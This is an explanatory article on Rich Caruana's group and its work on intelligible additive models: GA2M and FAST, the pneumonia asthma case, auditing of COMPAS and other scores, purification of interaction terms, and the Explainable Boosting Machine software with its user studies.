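# Rich Caruana's students, collaborators and influence on intelligible machine learning

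## Making additive models accurate: Yin Lou, Johannes Gehrke and Giles Hooker, 2010 to 2015

Rich Caruana studies intelligible machine learning, or predictive models that people can understand, at Microsoft Research. Since about 2010, he and a changing group of students, interns and colleagues have tried to build models whose workings are fully visible and that predict about as well as models too complicated to follow. Their main product is a modern form of the generalized additive model (GAM), a statistical method that Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed at Stanford in the late 1980s. Microsoft distributes the group's version as open-source software called Explainable Boosting Machine.

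The work began from a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. Linear regression multiplies each feature of a case, such as a patient's age, by one weight and adds up the results. A reader can see what every feature contributes, but the model fits badly wherever the true relation is not a straight line. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks usually fit much better, but they are harder to interpret. A random forest, for example, averages so many decision trees that nobody can tell from reading them how age affects the prediction.

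Caruana had run into this problem in the mid-1990s, when he worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the form of linear regression that predicts probabilities. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Another method in the study generated readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

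The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they could not find out what else the networks had learned, so they went ahead with logistic regression.

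### The three Cornell researchers

Yin Lou was a doctoral student at Cornell and the first author of the two papers that set out the method. His formal supervisor was Johannes Gehrke, a computer scientist there who worked mainly on databases. Microsoft's list of Gehrke's former Cornell group dates Lou's doctorate to May 2014 and gives no co-adviser, although it gives one for several other students. Caruana was therefore Lou's co-author but not, on paper, his supervisor. Lou was connected to Microsoft through internships, and his web page lists summers at Microsoft Research in 2011 and 2012. He later worked at LinkedIn and Airbnb, and since August 2018 he has been at Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology company, in Sunnyvale, California. He continued to publish with Caruana until at least 2021.

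Gehrke was a professor at Cornell from 1999 to 2015, began working in Microsoft's product groups in 2013, and directed Microsoft Research's Redmond laboratory from 2020 to 2023. An undated Microsoft biography describes him as a Technical Fellow working on the company's Copilot assistants.

Giles Hooker, then a statistician at Cornell, joined for the second paper, in 2013. He had written his 2004 Stanford thesis under Jerome Friedman, who devised gradient boosting, the training method central to the group's models. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Giles Hooker* lists Friedman as his adviser and does not list Lou among his students. Hooker later moved to Berkeley, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and then to the University of Pennsylvania, where Wharton's *Giles Hooker* lists him as a professor of statistics and data science and chair of his department. He still works on the subject,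 and the American Statistical Association's programme for August 2026 includes his invited talk "Explanations and Machine Learning: Are We Learning Anything?"

### What an additive model computes

A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b0 is a constant baseline, and x1 to xn are the features. Each f is a shape function, a curve showing how much each value of one feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale of the sum. If the outcome is a number, such as the strength of a concrete sample, g leaves it unchanged. If the outcome is yes or no, g turns the probability p of a yes into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because the sum can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

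Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM lets the curves bend, and a reader can still see the whole model in n graphs.

The pneumonia data in the 2015 paper illustrate this. Of the patients, 10.86% died, which is a log-odds of −2.105. Suppose that is the baseline and every feature except age contributes nothing. For patients of 85 and over, the age curve adds about 0.35, giving a log-odds of −1.755, or a risk of death of about 14.7%. Below age 50, the curve subtracts about 0.25, giving −2.355, or a risk of about 8.7%. A real patient has 45 other features that also affect the sum, and they change how many percentage points age adds to or subtracts from the risk. If the other features already put a patient's risk at 50%, the same +0.35 would raise it to nearly 59%.

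### Small trees against splines

Statisticians usually built a GAM's curves from splines, which are smooth curves made by joining polynomial pieces. They added a penalty to limit wiggling. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) tested whether small decision trees would do better, in what was, to their knowledge, the largest experiment on GAMs up to then. It covered 12 datasets, six with a numerical outcome and six with a yes-or-no outcome. A decision tree that uses only one feature and has two leaves splits that feature's values at a single point, predicting one value below the split and another above it.

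They combined these curves with three ways of fitting a model:

- Least squares, which works for splines only, solves for all the coefficients together.
- Backfitting learns one whole curve at a time from the error that the other curves leave. Once it has been through all the features it discards the first curve, learns it again, and goes round until the curves settle.
- Gradient boosting also goes round the features but discards nothing. All curves start at zero. The algorithm computes the residuals (the true outcomes minus the current predictions), fits a tiny tree to them using the first feature alone, adds that tree to the first curve, and moves on to the second feature. After hundreds or thousands of rounds each curve is a sum of that many small steps.

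The best method was boosting with bagging inside it. Bagging means training the same model on many random samples of the data and averaging the results. Each boosting step added the average of 100 small trees instead of a single tree. On a scale where a spline GAM fitted by least squares has an error of 1.00, the best tree version, whose number of leaves was chosen on validation data, averaged 0.95 across the datasets. Linear and logistic regression averaged 1.45 and random forests 0.84.

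The trees had to be very small. On the regression tasks, the average error was 0.96 with two-leaf trees and 1.09 with sixteen-leaf trees, which did worse than the splines. Backfitting was nearly as accurate as boosting on the regression tasks, but some of its runs on the classification tasks diverged or never finished.

To find out why the trees did better, Lou and colleagues trained each model on ten different samples of the same data. The spline models hardly changed from sample to sample, but they sometimes repeated the same error because they smoothed away real structure. Small bagged trees made less of this error and varied only a little more. The paper also argues that a good curve should be able to jump, because water freezes at a definite temperature and people who decide on loans or medical treatment often use cut-offs. This is a fair argument, but the trees produce jagged graphs,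 in which a real threshold and an accident of the sample can look alike.

The remaining gap between GAMs and random forests varied widely across datasets. On the concrete data, the best GAM was slightly more accurate than the forest, with a typical error of 4.89 against 4.98. On a task of telling the letters A to M from the rest of the alphabet, the best GAM got 17.2% of cases wrong and the forest 6.2%. No choice of curves could have closed that gap, because the meaning of one measurement in the letter data depends on the value of another, and a sum of separate curves cannot represent that dependence.

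### Adding pairs of features

In 2013 Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added the missing piece. Their GA2M is a GAM with a limited number of two-feature terms:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

A function of two features can still go on paper, as a heat map, so every term remains open to inspection. The difficulty is choosing the pairs. A hundred features make 4,950 of them and 5,000 features make about 12.5 million. The procedure runs as follows:

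1. Fit the single-feature curves by boosting, until no further cut on any one feature lowers the error.
2. Freeze those curves and compute the residuals.
3. Score every pair of features on the residuals with a quick test named FAST, and rank the pairs.
4. Keep the pairs at the top of the ranking and fit a two-feature function for each, again by boosting on the residuals.

Freezing is a shortcut that avoids refitting the whole model each time the procedure adds a new pair. Refitting would be ideal, but it takes far too long on large datasets.

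FAST rests on a simple idea. If two features interact, then a very crude model of the two together should already remove a good part of the residual error. So FAST makes one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries all positions for the two cuts and keeps the best. Suppose that four cases, one in each quadrant, have these residuals:

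| | Low x2 | High x2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Low x1** | +1 | −1 |
| **High x1** | −1 | +1 |

The squared residuals add up to 4. A cut on x1 alone separates the top row from the bottom row, but each row averages zero, so the best prediction is zero on both sides and the error stays at 4. A cut on x2 alone also leaves the error at 4. With both cuts, each quadrant holds a single value, so the prediction is exact and the error falls to 0. In his lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) uses the same pattern, under its usual name of parity, as the extreme case of an interaction, in which neither feature alone carries any information about the answer.

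FAST is quick because it needs only the total residual and the number of cases in each quadrant to compare cuts, and it can build a table of these in one pass through the data. The error after two cuts is the sum of the squared residuals minus, for each quadrant, the square of its total residual divided by its number of cases. Given the total for one quadrant and the totals on either side of each cut, the algorithm finds the other three by subtraction. It also groups the values of each feature into a few bins, eight in the main experiments, so that there are few cuts to try.

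Lou and colleagues tested FAST's ranking on 10,000 cases from an artificial function with ten features and 11 interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of the interacting pairs first, then one false pair, then the last interacting pair. The run took about 10 seconds, mostly to fit the single-feature curves. Grove, probably the most accurate interaction detector at the time, ranked all 11 correctly but took almost a week.

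On ten real datasets, adding pairwise interactions closed most of the gap between plain GAMs and random forests. The first two rows below are averages relative to a plain GAM, and the others are results on single tasks. Lower is better in every row.

| Task | Linear or logistic | GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five regression tasks, relative error | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
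| Five classification tasks, relative error | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Letters, % wrong | 27.5 | 17.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Gisette (5,000 features), % wrong | 15.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Pole (telecommunications), typical error | 30.4 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 11.4 |

These results and the rival method both date from 2013, so comparisons from 2026 are a better guide to choosing a model today. The averages also hide differences between tasks; on the letters, the GA2M still made 40% more mistakes than the forest. The models contained up to 1,000 pairs each, which is too many heat maps for a person to study. The experiment showed that two-feature terms are enough for high accuracy on many tasks, but it didn't show that a model small enough to read would be as accurate.

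The paper also compares a GA2M using the pairs FAST chose with one using the same number of random pairs. On Pole, the random pairs reduced the error from 21.6 to 11.4, nearly as much as FAST's pairs did. Pole has fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so a random 1,000 includes most of them. Gisette is the better test. Random pairs gave 3.5% errors there and FAST's pairs gave 2.9%, a modest advantage for FAST given how much the results varied.

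FAST has two limits as a way to find real interactions. First, it tests each pair separately, so correlated features can produce false pairs. If x1 and x2 interact and x6 closely follows x1, then x2 and x6 will seem to interact as well. Lou and colleagues showed in an artificial example that if the true pair is also in the model, the false pair loses weight as boosting continues, because the true pair explains the same residuals better. Second, FAST needs a lot of data. In simulations with 10 features and a million cases, it usually ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 features, it needed at least a million cases to get an average precision above 0.7 (1 is a perfect ranking), and it did badly when there were fewer cases than pairs. Few medical datasets have close to a million cases.

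### Back to the pneumonia patients

The 2015 paper reused one of the datasets from the 1990s project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. By then Lou was at LinkedIn and Gehrke at Microsoft. Paul Koch of Microsoft Research, Marc Sturm of NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and Noémie Elhadad of Columbia University had joined as collaborators. The GA2M used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, so it had 56 graphs in all. A doctor could read them all in an afternoon, which made this a fairer test of the group's aim than the models with 1,000 pairs.

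On the 4,352 patients that Caruana and colleagues held back for testing, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the plain GAM, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. They call the differences not huge, and with fewer than about 500 deaths in the test set, the order of the top few models could easily be due to chance. The logistic regression used age bands and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up by hand. When the GA2M had to use the same ranges in a side experiment, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its lead over logistic regression. That lead therefore came largely from letting the data determine where the curves bend.

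The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a graph in which asthma lowers the risk of death. The model's owner can delete the term or redraw the graph by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term does not push predictions up or down overall, because the training procedure shifts each curve to average zero over the patients and leaves the overall death rate to b0. The graphs also showed two suspicious effects that the 1990s study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps again because such patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset had no patients recorded in that range. Whoever compiled it had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

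In his slides, Caruana warns against dropping asthma from the data before training: "Must keep potentially offending features in model!" According to the 2015 paper, adding or removing a feature changes the curves of features correlated with it. Without an asthma column, the good outcomes of asthmatics would partly show up in the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease, where they are harder to spot.

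A weakness of editing is that the new height of the asthma term rests on medical judgement, since no hospital could ethically withhold care from asthmatics to measure their untreated risk. Caruana and colleagues also did not try an edited model on patients. They did show that a dangerous pattern is easy to find and remove in a GA2M, which was not true of the neural networks of the 1990s.

A second study in the same paper tested the method on a harder problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. It used 3,956 features and nearly 200,000 training patients. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.783, level with boosted trees and ahead of random forests at 0.767. But it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read as graphs. The paper therefore explains predictions one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk.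 For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were all drugs, most of them for cancer or for the side effects of its treatment. Together they add 1.54 to the log-odds. The paper describes that as tripling the odds of readmission, though by its own formula the factor is about 4.7.

Reading a single prediction in this way is easier than checking the model. Someone looking for another problem like the asthma one still has to examine the graphs and know which details to trust. The pneumonia age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, then drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of insurance may explain the first jump, are unsure about the second, and suspect that the drop is overfitting to a handful of very old patients. They acknowledge that any of these details might reflect overfitting, a correlated feature, an unmeasured factor, or a real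 change in how people of that age live and receive care. Their error bars, which show how much the curve varied over 100 rounds of bagging, could not settle these questions. Hooker was still working on proper confidence intervals for such curves in 2026.

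## Auditing other models and testing their own graphs: Sarah Tan, Ben Lengerich, Chun-Hao Chang and Giles Hooker, from 2016

In the second half of the 2010s, Caruana's group also began using additive models to examine other people's secret models, and it began testing how far its own graphs could be trusted. Three doctoral students, all of whom interned at Microsoft Research, led much of this work.

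Sarah Tan earned her doctorate in statistics at Cornell. According to her homepage, Giles Hooker and Martin Wells advised her and Caruana served on her committee, a more formal tie to him than Yin Lou had. She is now Director of Responsible AI at the software company Salesforce and a visiting scientist at Cornell, according to Salesforce's *Sarah Tan*.

According to the Lengerich Lab website, Ben Lengerich studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon under Eric Xing and did postdoctoral work at MIT and the Broad Institute under Manolis Kellis. He joined the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2024 and is an assistant professor of statistics there.

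Chun-Hao Chang was a student of Anna Goldenberg at the University of Toronto, and Caruana hosted his internship in the summer of 2019. Chang's CV, dated August 2022, lists him as a research scientist at Meta.

### Copying a secret score

COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and American courts have used it in bail decisions. Its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their COMPAS scores and whether they later reoffended. Most auditing methods of the time would have required feeding invented defendants into COMPAS to see how the score changed, which an outsider with only these records can't do.

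In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) worked out what an auditor can learn from the records alone. The auditor trains two additive models on the same people and features, a mimic model to predict the score and an outcome model to predict what the people actually did. Both models are sums of curves, so the auditor can subtract the outcome model's age curve from the mimic model's and see at which ages the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. There is no obvious way to do this with two random forests or two neural networks.

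The two models must be on the same scale. For a score that Chicago's police used, real risk barely changed with the score below 350 and then rose sharply, so Tan and colleagues first rescaled the score to rise in line with the log-odds of the outcome. They also retrained both models on many random splits of the data to put a confidence interval around each difference. Each interval applies to a single point, such as age 50, and not to a whole curve.

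Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In 2006, Caruana, Cristian Bucilă and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published an early form of it, which they called model compression, to replace large models with small, fast ones. Distillation has since been used with the group's own software. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) starts from TabPFN-2, a large model for predicting from tables, uses a post-hoc explanation method to find the pairs of features it relies on, and passes those pairs to an Explainable Boosting Machine. The tests use datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases, where the older FAST ranking has little data to work with.

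Tan and colleagues audited four scores. The table compares the typical error of the mimic model, including two-feature terms, with that of a random forest trained on the same task.

| Score | What it predicts | Scale | Additive mimic | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 1–10 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | Default on a loan | 2–36 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | 0–500 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
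| Stop-and-Frisk | Carrying a weapon | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models matched on the number of prior offences and on ages from 20 to 70. They differed on people over 70, who made up only 0.5% of the records, and on 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the mimic model rated as low risk even though their real risk of reoffending seemed to be the highest of all. The mimic model also overestimated the risk for African Americans and women, and underestimated it for white defendants and men, compared with the actual outcomes.

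The outcomes are an imperfect standard because, as Tan and colleagues point out, past discrimination against African Americans may have affected them. If so, the outcome model's curve for race already contains some bias, and the gap between the two models may understate the problem.

### Can the copy be wrong about the original?

The curves describe the mimic model, which may not match the score accurately. Tan and colleagues therefore tried the method on two scores whose workings are at least partly public. The Stop-and-Frisk score is a sum that other researchers had proposed for New York's police: three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. Chicago's police had released 16 features and stated that their score used eight of them. Given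 all 16, the mimic model assigned importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

These results are encouraging, although the first score was easy to mimic and the COMPAS mimic fits much less closely. Its error of 2 points is large on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly, guessing the average for everybody would give an error of about 2.9, so the mimic model would account for only about half of the variation.

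The most likely explanation for the error is that COMPAS uses information that the ProPublica records lack. The simplicity of additive models can't be the reason, because the random forest did no better. A shortage of training data doesn't explain much either, since adding 3,000 defendants reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether a score uses information missing from the records. If COMPAS uses a missing fact that helps predict reoffending, the mimic model and the outcome model will tend to go wrong on the same people, so their errors will be correlated. The 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, and for the other three scores it included zero or came very close to it.

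If a missing feature is correlated with race, the curve for race will include some of that feature's influence. The audit is therefore evidence that COMPAS scores black and white defendants differently when their recorded features are the same, and that the difference is larger than their outcomes justify, but not that COMPAS takes race as an input. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and her colleagues later examined the question of race using the same records.

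The method's best feature is that the auditor needn't know in advance what to look for. In the Lending Club data, for example, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later ones. The effect was much weaker in the mimic model, perhaps because the company updated its score slowly.

### One model, many graphs

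An audit of this kind relies on each curve having only one meaning, which is no longer true once a model contains two-feature terms. For example, subtracting an amount from the age curve and adding it to the heat map for age and sex changes both graphs but leaves every prediction the same. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019), Lengerich, Tan, Chang, Hooker and Caruana proposed a rule for choosing one version of the graphs and a fast way to compute it.

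A function of two yes/no features that equals 1 when both are yes and 0 otherwise can be written in more than one way. The obvious way is a two-feature table with a 1 in one cell and no main effects (a main effect is what a feature contributes on its own). Another way is to give a full point for a yes on the first feature and use the table to subtract that point when the second feature is no. The first version suggests that neither feature matters alone, and the second suggests that only the first feature does.

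The rule is that an interaction may contain only what no single feature can carry. In practice, every row and every column of the two-feature table must average zero, weighted by how common each combination is in the data. Statisticians know the result as the functional ANOVA, and Hooker had published a method for computing it with correlated features in 2007. The newer algorithm works as follows, here for the case in which each feature is independently yes half the time:

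1. Average each row, subtract the average from the row and add it to the first feature's main effect. The "yes" row contains 1 and 0, so it becomes 0.5 and −0.5, and the main effect of a yes goes up by 0.5.
2. Do the same with the columns and the second feature. The four cells are now 0.25 or −0.25.
3. Repeat until all rows and columns average zero. With unevenly distributed data, fixing the columns can disturb the rows, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that the process converges quickly.
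4. Move the average of each main effect into the baseline.

These steps don't change any prediction, because every amount removed from one term is added to another. The next table shows the result, along with the result for a population in which each feature is independently yes 80% of the time.

| Purified term | Yes 50% of the time | Yes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Main effect of a yes | +0.25 | +0.16 |
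| Main effect of a no | −0.25 | −0.64 |
| Interaction, both yes | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| Interaction, one yes and one no | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Interaction, both no | +0.25 | +0.64 |

For a case with two yeses, the right-hand column adds up to 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 1, as it should. The function is the same in both columns; only the population differs. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore get different purified graphs from the same model, and both sets would be correct.

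Purification thus needs an estimate of how the features are distributed, which is hard to get with many features and limited data. Lengerich and colleagues tried treating all combinations of feature values as equally likely, using their frequencies in the training data, and blending the two. When they applied purification to models of COMPAS, the choice of estimate changed how strong the main effects looked.

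How much purification matters depends on how the model was trained. Ordinary boosted trees with two splits do not put effects into single-feature curves first. In such a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an error that purification removed. A GA2M fits its single-feature curves before its pairs, and in a GA2M for deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve. It still markedly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement involved in many interactions. Some purified curves were also rougher than before, which means that the heat maps had been hiding noise.

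### Equally accurate models that disagree

Purification determines which graphs belong to a given model, but another training method may produce a different model that is just as accurate. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues compared nine ways of training a GAM on ten datasets, which ranged from 457 patients with suspected heart disease to 284,807 card transactions. Five of the nine, including Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), splines and bagged one-split trees from the XGBoost package, had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their graphs often showed different patterns in the same data.

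The sharpest contrast was between the standard EBM and a sparse variant that Chang and colleagues built for the study. The standard EBM adds trees for each feature in turn, while the variant always adds the next tree to whichever feature reduces the error most. This gives strong features most of the credit and leaves little for weaker ones correlated with them. On the COMPAS data the two models were about equally accurate (AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745), but the standard EBM showed a clear effect of race and the variant showed almost none. Someone who saw only the variant's graph might conclude that the data contained no racial disparity.

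The sparse variant also did worse on some small groups. Its prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 0.5% higher than the standard model's for all defendants and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the sparse variant did better for the 11 Native Americans. The evidence is firmer in a census dataset on income, where the sparse variant's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category. But the variant is a greedy procedure made for the comparison, so its failures are weak evidence about the carefully optimised sparse models that Rudin advocates.

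Chang and colleagues also looked for known oddities in intensive-care records. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff often skip the test for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing results with the average, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at 332, while the spline smooths the drop away and distorts the curve from 300 to 600. For blood pressure, the tree-based models show dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above such thresholds.

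Another experiment in the same paper weakens that second interpretation. Chang and colleagues kept the real patients but replaced their outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth spline model, so the true curve for blood pressure had no jumps. The tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Trees therefore find some thresholds that don't exist, as well as real ones that splines miss.

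The paper recommends tree-based models and ranks EBM first overall, narrowly ahead of XGBoost. One of the six criteria rewards models for spreading their predictions over many features, which EBM does best by design. Without that criterion, XGBoost would be clearly first. XGBoost was also better at recovering the true curves from artificial outcomes, scoring 52 out of 100 in the worst case against 38 for EBM and 35 for splines.

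Chang later built a neural version of the GA2M out of trees that a network can adjust gradually during training. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) report in *NODE-GAM* that the model matched EBM on medium-sized datasets and beat it by up to 7% on large ones.

### Confidence intervals without retraining

The usual way to check whether a jump in a curve would reappear in a new sample of data is to retrain the model on hundreds of random resamples and see how much the curve moves. This is slow, and for boosted trees it has no theoretical guarantee. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative. Hooker is the senior author, and the Tan here is Kevin Tan, his colleague at Wharton.

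Ordinary boosting adds each new tree t to the curve f, scaled by a learning rate λ. The new method keeps a running average. After b rounds,

f_b = ((b − 1)/b) f_(b−1) + (λ/b) t_b

As the rounds go on, new trees change the curve less, and it settles too low. In a simplified case where the trees fit the remaining error y − f perfectly, the average stops moving when f = λ(y − f), which gives f = λy/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, that is half the true value. The method corrects this by multiplying the result by (1 + λ)/λ.

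As a result, the finished curve is, at every point, a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights the algorithm can calculate. If the outcomes have random noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the curve is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, after the same correction. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the curve. EBM sorts each feature's values into a few hundred bins at most, so the time to compute an interval doesn't grow with the number of cases.

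In a simulation with 1,000 cases and five features, repeated retraining produced intervals that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but contained it 29% of the time. Intervals from a version of the new method contained it 95.1% of the time, and the method took 3 seconds instead of 26. However, its predictions were less accurate, with a typical error of 0.66 compared with 0.51, and its intervals were nearly seven times as wide.

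The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The true relation is a sum of single-feature curves, with no interactions.
- Each curve has a limited slope, so it can't jump.
- The noise is independent from case to case and has the same variance everywhere.
- The positions of the splits don't depend on the outcomes used to set the trees' values, and after some point the trees stop adapting to the data.
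- Different features don't carry nearly the same information. The fastest version needs the much stronger condition that their effects don't overlap at all.

The ban on jumps is awkward because the group originally argued for trees partly on the grounds that they can jump. Fang and colleagues' theory also covers only numerical outcomes so far, leaving yes-or-no outcomes and two-feature terms to future work, so researchers can't yet use the method to test whether the jumps in the pneumonia model's age curve are real.

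### Which explanations are hard to compute

Some questions about a model may take a long time to answer even if anyone can inspect it. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how the time needed to explain a GAM grows with the model's size. Its hardness results depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP and cover only single-feature curves.

One kind of explanation is the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision. Suppose a model approves a loan when the sum of its curves is above zero. A set of features is sufficient if the sum stays above zero even when every other feature takes its worst possible value. To find the smallest such set, an algorithm needs the highest and lowest points of each curve. It can then rank the features by how far each could move the sum, and fix them one at a time until the decision is guaranteed. This is fast for any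 GAM if every feature has a short list of possible values. If features are continuous, it remains fast for splines but becomes intractable for boosted trees and neural networks, because finding the extremes of even one curve can be hard. EBMs avoid this problem by sorting continuous values into a limited number of bins.

Even with binning, it is hard to determine whether a feature could ever change a yes-or-no decision, since some rare combination of the other features might bring the sum close enough to zero for that feature to change the outcome. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features, are easy to compute for a binned GAM's numerical prediction but hard to compute for a yes-or-no decision, because the final cut-off destroys the additivity that the fast calculation depends on. Rounding the model's coefficients to limited precision makes the problem manageable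 again. An EBM user can also avoid it by explaining the log-odds, which are still a sum of the curves.

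## Software, hospitals and language models: Harsha Nori, Zijie Wang, Ben Lengerich and Sebastian Bordt, 2019 to 2026

The Explainable Boosting Machine reached people outside the group in 2019 as part of InterpretML, a free Python package. Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins, Paul Koch and Caruana created it at Microsoft, and its project page credits them equally. Nori was still Caruana's colleague at Microsoft Research in 2024, and he co-wrote the group's main studies of how people and language models read the graphs that an Explainable Boosting Machine produces.

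Zijie Wang and Sebastian Bordt came to Microsoft Research as interns. Wang, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the work on a model editor that appeared in 2022. Bordt, who was at the University of Tübingen in Germany in 2024, worked with the group on language models.

### From GA2M to EBM

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a package that can train glass-box models or explain black-box models using post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Both approaches use the same commands, so a data scientist can easily compare them.

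EBM is a fast version of the GA2M, written in C++ and Python. Going round the features in turn and bagging both date from Lou's papers. Nori and colleagues put the emphasis on a very low learning rate, λ. Suppose that two columns hold exactly the same information and either could explain an effect of size r. If each feature in turn takes a fraction λ of what remains, the first gets λr, the second gets λ(1 − λ)r, the first then gets λ(1 − λ)²r, and so on. The totals are:

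first feature: r / (2 − λ)

second feature: (1 − λ)r / (2 − λ)

With a learning rate of λ = 1, the whole effect is assigned to the first feature. With λ = 0.01, which the paper recommends for the best results, the effect is split 50.3% to 49.7% between the two features, so their order hardly matters. The drawback is that one strong effect then appears as two moderate curves.

Bagging requires multiple copies of the model, and because the copies are independent, several processors can train them at the same time. Training is still somewhat slower than for similar black-box methods, but prediction is very fast because the finished model only looks up one value per term and adds the values.

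The InterpretML project page compares EBM with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on five public datasets. EBM has the highest AUC or ties for it on all five, but the next-best model is always within 0.003. On three of the datasets that model is logistic regression, so EBM's curves barely improved on a linear model there.

In 2021 Nori, Caruana and colleagues added a version with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that removing any one person's record from the training data would barely change the chance of getting any particular model. The method adds random noise during training, and the user chooses how strong the guarantee is.

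### Who uses it

Microsoft advertises on the project page that an EBM can train on 100 million cases in several hours and that a distributed version in its SynapseML can handle larger jobs. These claims are about capacity and give little indication of how many organisations use the software.

Seven data scientists who took part in Wang's 2022 study had all built GAMs for their jobs, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Three worked with such models several times a week. One had built a system that automatically smoothed the models' curves and removed the effects of missing values. Wang's team recruited them through InterpretML's online issue board, so their answers are evidence that some companies use these models but can't be used to estimate how many.

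Scientific use is easier to see, because by May 2024 the project page listed dozens of papers that used or discussed EBMs, on subjects including galaxies, concrete, phishing and football goals. The package's documentation, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, was still available in October 2025. Researchers continued to build on the method in 2026, in the work on distilling TabPFN-2 and on confidence intervals.

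### How data scientists read the graphs

While an intern at Microsoft, Harmanpreet Kaur of the University of Michigan began to study how people misinterpret readable models. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they meet in their work. They then built examples of these problems into a task in which a model uses 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the dataset, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly.

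Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model, six with InterpretML's GAM and five with SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the spike in the age curve at 38. One participant who saw it wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed a problem with two education columns that held the same information. EBM splits the credit between such columns.

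Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey with 197 usable responses. About half the respondents saw the normal plots, and the rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users, with more confidence and less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were rearranged. These results favour GAMs, but the two groups saw different plots of different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the model type from the effect of the plot design.

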